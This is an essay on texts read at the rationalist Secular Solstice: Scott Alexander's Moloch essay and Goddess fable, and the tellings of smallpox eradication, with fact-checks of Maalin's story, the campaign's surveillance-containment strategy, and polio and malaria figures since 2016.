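The Gardener's freedom from incentives also makes it frightening. In the essay that follows his account of deep atheism, Carlsmith observes that Alexander calls the choice between tyranny and disorder a very hard problem, but has made that choice by the end. People have overthrown tyrants before, but they could not overthrow the Gardener, or correct it if its makers had misunderstood what humans value. Carlsmith thinks the lessons of the twentieth century, such as individual rights and checks and balances, are easy to forget when one thinks of the world as a contest between abstract agents.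 He also lists factual questions that Alexander leaves open, including how badly goodness does in competition, how much coordination to expect from minds smarter than ours, and where the present economy would go if people left it alone. If kindness is only a small disadvantage in competition, a remedy much weaker than the Gardener might be enough.

Artir preferred a world with many overlapping institutions and a modest amount of altruism. The philosopher and psychologist who host the podcast Very Bad Wizards similarly asked, in *Granite Cocks vs Robot Overlords* (2021), whether Alexander had overlooked the anthropologist Joe Henrich and the economist Robert Frank, who explain much of human cooperation by inherited customs and by emotions such as guilt. This is a good reply about fishermen but a poor one about machines that never had the customs or the guilt. Artir admitted having no solution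 for superintelligence or copied minds.

There seems to be no record of anyone reading any part of "Meditations on Moloch" at a Solstice, though the archive is incomplete. The essay is best treated as background that many in the audience probably know, and as a darker account of the subject of Alexander's other text, which people do read aloud.

### How the Goddess wins

In August 2015, Alexander published the fable *The Goddess of Everything Else* on Slate Star Codex and named Yudkowsky's dialogue "The Gift We Give to Tomorrow" as the work most closely related to it. The dialogue explains how natural selection produced love. Alexander turns that explanation into a contest between two goddesses and continues it into the future.

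Alexander opens by saying he thinks evil is fertile and good twists what evil has made. This reverses Tolkien, where evil can't create anything and has to corrupt what good has made, as Morgoth twists Elves into Orcs. The Goddess of Cancer brings the first cells to life with the only words she ever speaks, "KILL CONSUME MULTIPLY CONQUER". The Goddess of Everything Else then shows the cells flowers, tigers and dolphins. The cells long for what they see, but tell her they can't help what they are.

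The Goddess of Everything Else tells the cells that multiplying devotedly enough will lead to her, without asking them to change. They join together to form birds, one cell becoming part of an eye and another a neuron. The birds fly to fresh islands and multiply far beyond the cells that stayed in the swamp, so they obey the Goddess of Cancer better than before.

The Goddess of Cancer responds by tempting the members of each group to cheat it, so cells inside the animals divide and grow into tumours. She also sets the groups against each other, and whole species die out. The pattern repeats twice on a larger scale. Animals form packs, hives and families, and humans form villages, but then wolves steal from their own pack, and tribes slaughter and enslave other tribes. The humans say that anyone who turns swords into ploughshares will be killed by the neighbours, which is a multipolar trap.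 The Goddess of Everything Else replies that chieftains who pursue her vision of art and plenty will have larger empires and fuller coffers. Villages unite for trade and protection, and civilization follows. Riots, coups and a nuclear war come later, but enough builders, scientists and artists survive to start again.

The Goddess's method makes sense as evolution. Suppose a hundred cells living separately leave 200 descendants, while a hundred cells in a body leave 300. Bodies will spread, though nothing in the process favours kindness. But if one cell in the body can leave six descendants instead of three by taking food from the rest, its offspring will spread inside the body and may kill it. Cooperation therefore wins only where the group's advantage is large and something restrains the cheats. In "Meditations on Moloch", Alexander lists cancer as one of fourteen traps and credits the immune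 system with holding it back. In the fable, the healthy cells simply remember the Goddess's words and keep cooperating.

In the last round, the Goddess of Everything Else shows children a galaxy full of minds, with bodies and brains free of Darwinian pressure, and they answer as their ancestors did. She told those ancestors that her vision would help them multiply, but she tells the children that she has been chiselling away at their old nature for so long that none of it remains. They are free to do everything else, and they leave for the stars.

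### What the two readers leave out

Solstice audiences hear Alexander's *The Goddess of Everything Else (Abridged)*, which an editor adapted for two readers. One plays the Goddess of Everything Else, whose lines have a sing-song rhythm, and the other plays the Goddess of Cancer and the creatures. The repeated refusals are a little tedious on the page but work well aloud because listeners soon learn to expect them.

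The editor removed the opening about Tolkien, the passage about tumours, and the sentence in which the cooperating cells out-multiply the others. Each cut is sensible in a long reading, but together they make the argument harder to follow. Listeners hear the Goddess promise that multiplication will lead to her service, and then that the cells joined hands and flew away. Because they don't hear that the joined cells won by the other goddess's standard, the change sounds like a conversion. The line about richer coffers remains and makes the same point about chieftains, but it comes two rounds later.

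Losing the tumours matters less, since the thieving wolves still show cheating from within. The editor also cut a moment after the tribal wars when the Goddess of Cancer decides that tribes may not be so bad after all. That moment reminds readers that people can cooperate very well to kill other people.

### Can the myth and the essay both be right?

Though their moods differ, both texts describe a past in which competition rewarded whatever won, and groups that worked together often won. They differ on whether cooperation can be relied on to keep winning. In "The Goddess of Everything Else", the Goddess's gains are permanent, and each round binds the creatures to her more tightly. "Meditations on Moloch" compares good times to a dead whale on the sea floor, a supply of food that runs out. Alexander is closer to the fable's confidence when he writes in the essay that Elua is somehow still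 here and that the gods who oppose him keep meeting with accidents. Carlsmith asked where goodness would get such an advantage if it is only one of many goals a mind might have.

The fable's ending is its weakest part by the essay's reasoning. If most of the people among the stars have lost the urge to multiply and a few have kept it, the few will eventually outnumber the rest. In the story, only the "omnibenevolent angels" who rule over the billions in the Goddess's last vision could prevent this, and they closely resemble the essay's Gardener. The editor kept the phrase, but a listener who doesn't know the essay will probably think it is just decorative.

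A deeper problem is that only survivors can look back on evolution's record. Bostrom calls "Panglossian" the view that evolution's long record of progress is a good reason to expect more. Suppose, he writes, that life dies out on 99.9 percent of the planets where it begins, before observers evolve. Of a million such planets, a thousand would have observers, and all of them would look back on an unbroken rise from simple cells to thinking beings. If life died out on only 1 percent of planets, 990,000 would have observers, and they would look back on the same rise. So people can't tell from the rise alone which kind of universe they live in.

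This objection undermines the early rounds most, because nobody could tell the story on a planet where cells never formed animals. People could still have told stories on an Earth where tribes never stopped raiding each other, so trade, science and democracy are some evidence that cooperation can do well, even after allowing for Bostrom's point. His other objection, that a real trend can still end, applies to them too. Prosperity has grown partly because people want fewer children than they could support and because babies take years to grow up. Neither has to be true of minds that can copy themselves. Bostrom argues only that we should be less confident that the trend will continue, not that it will end.

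Hearing "a tidy little myth like The Goddess of Everything Else" at the 2017 Bay Area Solstice made one attendee worry about a "false appearance of consensus". The attendee also objected that organizers had reused important speeches unchanged from the year before, as if nobody had learned anything since. The attendee had once hoped for a ceremony that gave the audience five minutes to consider whether to go on with it, set aside a place for objectors to stand, and even planted a few people in the crowd to break the pressure to conform.

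The complaint applies especially to this text. The second reader objects in every round, but the Goddess always has an answer and the second reader always turns out to be wrong. Someone who thinks the second reader had a point about swords and ploughshares has no chance to say so.

Arnold defended the repetition as part of what makes a ritual feel sacred. He thought a large event restricted to what everybody believes would be too bland to move anyone. But he liked the idea of letting people signal disagreement silently during the ceremony and setting aside a place to argue about it afterwards.

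## Why is the eradication of smallpox told at the Solstice, and is the telling accurate?

The eradication of smallpox is a real example of cooperation winning, which "The Goddess of Everything Else" promises in the form of a myth. The virus had killed people for thousands of years, and no God or law of nature was going to stop it. Between 1967 and 1977, health workers wiped it out with support from both sides of the Cold War. For an audience that has just heard "Beyond the Reach of God", the story is evidence that people can sometimes provide the protection that the universe does not.

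Solstice organizers have used two main tellings. A writer who signs as Jai posted "500 Million, But Not a Single One More" in December 2014. In 2016, Arnold and three other speakers told *The Story of Smallpox* at the Secular Solstice in New York, as the speech for the Moment of Darkness.

### Smallpox as a mad god

Jai begins with the first victim, somebody's child and friend, who died without knowing why, before anyone could write down their name. Jai then follows the disease through Egypt, Rome, India and the Americas, calling it a mad god, a demon and a monster, and doesn't use the word "smallpox" until the last line. People begin to fight back with inoculation in China and Edward Jenner's vaccine in 1796, and finally corner the disease in Somalia. Jai ends by reminding readers that they belong to the species that eradicated it.

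The number in the title comes from Donald Henderson, the American doctor who led the World Health Organization (WHO) campaign for most of its final decade. He was estimating deaths in the disease's last hundred years, from about 1877 to 1977. Jai and the New York speakers present the figure as the toll for all of history, which must be much higher. Henderson also estimated that smallpox killed 300 million people in the twentieth century. If both estimates are right, about 200 million people died between 1877 and 1900, or nearly nine million a year, compared with about four million a year afterwards. Vaccination spread in that time, which may explain some of the drop, but both estimates are better treated as rough guesses.

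Jai also writes that smallpox killed a thousand Europeans every day in the eighteenth century. This follows from a common estimate of 400,000 deaths a year, or about 1,100 a day.

In May 2023, Jai rechecked the essay's facts and corrected two claims. The original said smallpox killed more than fifty million Native Americans. Jai could find no source for this, only a 2019 estimate that 55 million people in the Americas died of all causes after the Europeans arrived. War, hunger and forced removal made people more vulnerable to disease, so it is hard to say how many deaths smallpox alone caused. Jai changed the number to more than ten million, a lower bound held with 80 percent confidence. Jai also moved the start of inoculation in China from the tenth century to the fifteenth, because the evidence for the earlier date is weak. Solstice scripts copied before these corrections will still contain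 the old claims unless someone has updated them.

### Four speakers and one candle

The New York speech starts in a dark auditorium with a single candle, which each speaker picks up in turn. Nelson Lugo told the audience that on their way home they would pass someone wrapped in blankets on the pavement, trying to survive the night, and that whatever they did about it, they would then pass another. He said they might conclude that the world's unfairness is a bottomless pit, and he did not rule out that they were right. He denied that the universe has any "long moral arc" leading to justice, and said that people simply do their best, which sometimes isn't good enough.

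Glen Raphael then told the story of Ali Maow Maalin, a Somali hospital cook who in 1977 became the last person to catch smallpox naturally. Arnold followed with the Soviet Union's plan to use the virus as a weapon. He said he had expected the story to end with eradication until he began researching it. The last speaker, Miranda, described how Maalin recovered, joined the fight against polio and died of malaria during a later polio outbreak. After a silence in his memory, someone put out the candle.

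### What happened to Maalin

In the speech, Maalin catches smallpox while spending fifteen minutes walking a sick six-year-old girl to a car. He actually caught it during a car ride. According to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Remembering Ali Maalin* (2018), a driver carrying two infected children got lost and stopped at Maalin's hospital to ask the way to the isolation camp, and Maalin got in to guide him. When the driver asked if he had been vaccinated, Maalin told him not to worry about it. Maalin had worked as a smallpox vaccinator, but he was afraid of the needle and had avoided vaccination by holding his arm as if he had already had the injection.

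Raphael told the audience that Maalin then hid his illness because he did not want to be locked away, which agrees with the more detailed histories. Some health organizations and journalists have been less candid. Anyiam-Osigwe (2021), in *The world's last smallpox patient*, credits Maalin with staying at home as instructed and so infecting nobody, and WVTF's *Last Person To Get Smallpox Dedicated His Life To Ending Polio* (2013) describes him as careful not to spread the disease. Doctors first treated him for malaria, then mistook his rash for chickenpox and sent him home, where many friends visited him. A nurse finally reported him, possibly for the reward. Khan, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Digitization of Historical Data from Somalia’s Last Smallpox Outbreaks 1976-1977*, explain that the campaign paid 200 Somali shillings to whoever reported the first confirmed case in an outbreak.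 Henderson called Maalin's case "a classic one in depicting omissions and mistakes in program operations".

Raphael's figure of 161 contacts is correct, and 41 of them had never had the vaccine. He said that health workers vaccinated 50,000 people over the following months, but they vaccinated 54,777 in two weeks. None of the contacts fell ill.

Miranda's part is less reliable. She said Maalin told frightened parents that he had almost died. But he had the mild form, variola minor, which Khan and colleagues say typically killed between 0.4 and 1.5 percent of patients, and he recovered without complications. The last natural case of the deadly form, according to *Smallpox Eradication*, was Rahima Banu in Bangladesh in 1975. In a 2006 interview, Maalin said he told parents "not to do something foolish like me". Miranda also said that he spent much of the rest of his life fighting polio, but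 he became a polio vaccinator only in 2004, 27 years after his illness and nine years before his death in 2013.

### The laboratory and the weapons

Raphael mentioned a small laboratory outbreak after Maalin's case and said it was quickly contained, but he left out that it killed someone. *Cases of high consequence infectious diseases identified in the UK, 1962–2023* identifies the victim as Janet Parker, a photographer at a British medical school where researchers worked with smallpox. She died in September 1978. Her mother caught the disease in the same outbreak and survived. The omission is strange in a speech meant to help people face death, and it makes the virus seem safer in storage than it was.

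Arnold said that a Russian scientist, whom he did not name, had led the Soviet biological weapons program, come to the United States ten years after eradication, and claimed to have dismantled it after a change of heart. The description best fits Ken Alibek, who was born in Kazakhstan and arrived in 1992, thirteen years after eradication. Alibek had been the deputy head of Biopreparat, the agency that ran much of the program. He described helping to wind down some of its work, but he also warned that Russia might be continuing it in secret. Arnold was right to tell the audience that he didn't know how far to trust the account, but he was less careful a moment later, when he stated as fact that the Soviets had quietly dismantled the program.

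He concluded, with suitable caution, that people live in a branch of history where smallpox "might never kill again." Soon afterwards, in 2017, scientists reported building a related virus, horsepox, from its genetic sequence. Someone might be able to make smallpox the same way, so guarding the two remaining official stocks is no longer enough.

### How the campaign worked

Jai praises the Czech epidemiologist Karel Raška for devising the successful strategy but doesn't explain what it was. The New York speakers hint at it when they mention Maalin's contacts. Both tellings give most of the credit to people's decision to work together, though they had made that decision years before the effort succeeded.

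The WHO's member states resolved to eradicate smallpox in 1959, at the Soviet Union's suggestion, and aimed to vaccinate 80 percent of each country's population. Breman (2021) writes in *Smallpox* that health workers in India and in West and Central Africa gave more vaccinations than there were people in the census, but smallpox kept spreading because the vaccine was poor. In 1967, at most a tenth of the vaccine in use in the affected countries met WHO standards. Freeze-drying kept vaccine potent in hot places without refrigerators, and a cheap two-pronged needle, which held a drop of vaccine between its points, made it much easier to give.

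The other change was to vaccinate the people around each patient first. Suppose each patient would infect five unprotected people. To end the disease, mass vaccination has to protect more than four in every five people everywhere, including nomads and newborns. If workers can find each patient quickly, they only need to protect more than four of the five people that patient would have infected. William Foege, an American epidemiologist who helped develop this approach in Nigeria and India, had fought forest fires as a student by clearing a strip of ground that the flames could not cross. In *House on Fire*, Foege (2011) compares the strategy to pouring water on the burning house instead of on its neighbours.

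Searchers went from village to village asking about rashes. When they found a patient, they isolated the person at or near home, supplied food, and paid a guard to stand there day and night until the scabs had fallen off. They listed and vaccinated everyone the patient had met since falling ill, because vaccination several days after exposure could still prevent the disease or make it milder. Then they vaccinated the neighbours and all the villages within five kilometres, checking each household against a map and a census. They also telegraphed health officials wherever the patient had recently been. In India, the campaign first had to persuade officials that this would work better than mass vaccination. At one point 150,000 people were doing this work there.

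Smallpox was also an unusually good target. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* lists several reasons, including that the virus infects only humans, does not persist in the body after recovery, and causes an illness that is easy to recognize. It also notes that one dose of vaccine gives lasting protection. Earlier attempts to eradicate yellow fever had failed because monkeys carry it too. This limits the lesson in Jai's ending, that people should never forget what they can do when they band together. Determination mattered, and Foege counts the belief that eradication was possible among the reasons for success, but the same determination may achieve much less against a different disease.

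### Polio and malaria since 2016

The speech's polio figure is a good test of its accuracy. Miranda told the audience that the world had seen only 34 cases in 2016, which was about right for wild polio at the time of the speech. *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan* (Herriman, 2026) and *World Polio Day 2026* (The Sentinel, 2026) give the most recent totals.

| Year | Wild polio cases worldwide |
|---|---|
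| 2016 (as given in the speech) | 34 |
| 2017 | 22 |
| 2025 | 52 |
| 2026 (to late October) | 48 |

These figures leave out paralysis caused by strains descended from the oral vaccine, which has been more common than wild polio in most recent years. When smallpox ended, wild polio caused about 52,000 cases a year, so the campaign against it has been very successful. But for a decade it has made no visible progress on the last few dozen cases. Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports that Afghanistan had 42 cases by October, twice its total for 2025, and that officials blame the return of refugees from Pakistan. Most people who carry polio have no symptoms, so searchers can't find them by looking for sick children.

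Miranda also said that malaria had fallen 60 percent in the last decade. She was probably thinking of a WHO estimate that the death rate had fallen by that much between 2000 and 2015. The number of cases fell far less, and progress has largely stalled since. The WHO still estimates around 600,000 deaths a year, 95 percent of them in Africa according to allAfrica's *Five Years On From First Vaccine, Fight Against Malaria Sees Progress* (2026). The first malaria vaccine has begun to produce measurable results there.

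### Would a plainer story be better?

Many readers love Jai's essay, but one called it a misleading summary dressed up in metaphor. For example, Jai writes of "consuming" a remnant of the wounds, which sounds as though people ate scabs. Practitioners actually put material from the sores into the nose or under the skin. The reader thought first-hand accounts and a plain description of the campaign would have been more powerful.

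Foege's book is good evidence for this. He writes that "you can smell smallpox before you enter the patient's room", and compares the odour to a dead animal's. He remembers a young man sitting in a loincloth with bloody legs, trying not to move because any touch made his sores bleed. Foege also says the virus bore its victims no ill will, which fits Yudkowsky's neutral universe better than Jai's mad god does. Still, a crowd sitting in the dark can follow Jai's steady rhythm more easily than a chapter of epidemiology, and the essay covers thousands of years in a few minutes. The New York speech is a good compromise because it uses mostly plain language and focuses on one man.

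In *My Detailed Notes & Commentary from Secular Solstice*, written after the 2023 Berkeley event, Heninger raised a broader objection to the Solstice's stories of progress. He called the song "The Circle" a sort of "whig history", meaning a history that leaves out most of the past's complications so that everything seems to lead towards a goal. The song describes moral concern spreading from family to neighbours to all humanity, and then to animals and machines. Heninger argued that few real societies fit this sequence, and that even a correct prediction of future morals would not oblige anyone to adopt them now.

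He had no such complaint about smallpox. He greeted that evening's "Ballad of Smallpox Gone" with "Yay!", though he found it slightly militaristic, and hoped it would soon need new verses about polio. This is consistent, because anyone can check that a disease has ended, but not that moral progress follows a law. The smallpox story becomes whig history only when a speaker uses it to suggest that other problems will follow the same path. The New York speakers mostly avoided this. Lugo warned at the start that the story was not "as clean or convenient as I'd like", and Arnold said it was not about something inevitable. Lugo also promised that the story was true, but the telling contained several small errors.

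### "This Is a Dawn"

Nate Soares, a researcher at the AI safety institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, had used smallpox more confidently two years earlier. He wrote *This is a Dawn* (2014) as the closing speech of the Bay Area Solstice, for Oliver Habryka to deliver after everyone had relit their candles. It opens by claiming that humanity has conquered winter. Lugo later told his audience nearly the opposite, that people had not beaten winter even in its most basic form. Both had homeless people in mind. Soares soon acknowledges that more than a hundred million people have no shelter, but he first asks a warm and well-fed audience to notice how much their ancestors achieved.

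Soares describes his younger sister, who developed a tumour on her brain stem at twelve. In any earlier era she would have died before twenty. Surgeons put in a shunt to drain fluid, and she was almost twenty-three when he wrote the speech. He then reminds the audience that a million people will die within the week, which is about right, since some 55 million people die each year. He expects a billion more to die before people conquer death.

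Soares treats smallpox as the first in a series: "Polio is next. Malaria is on deck." Death is the target after those. His better reason for hope is that the universe offers people no mercy but doesn't resent their victories either. Nature, he writes, "does not fume" at the loss of smallpox. Soares describes no enemy, whereas in Jai's story people kill a god.

Soares's weakest claim is that a team that sets itself a goal and never gives up must either succeed or die. The polio campaign, which began in 1988, has done neither. He does admit that humanity may fail to overcome the dangers ahead, since their difficulty isn't matched to our abilities, and he promises only that people will face them with friends. He also worries that humanity might reach the stars but leave behind what made the journey worthwhile, a fear close to Alexander's in "Meditations on Moloch". He says the sun in his title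 has barely begun to rise, and that only those who come later will see the day, if the people in the room can make it a little farther.
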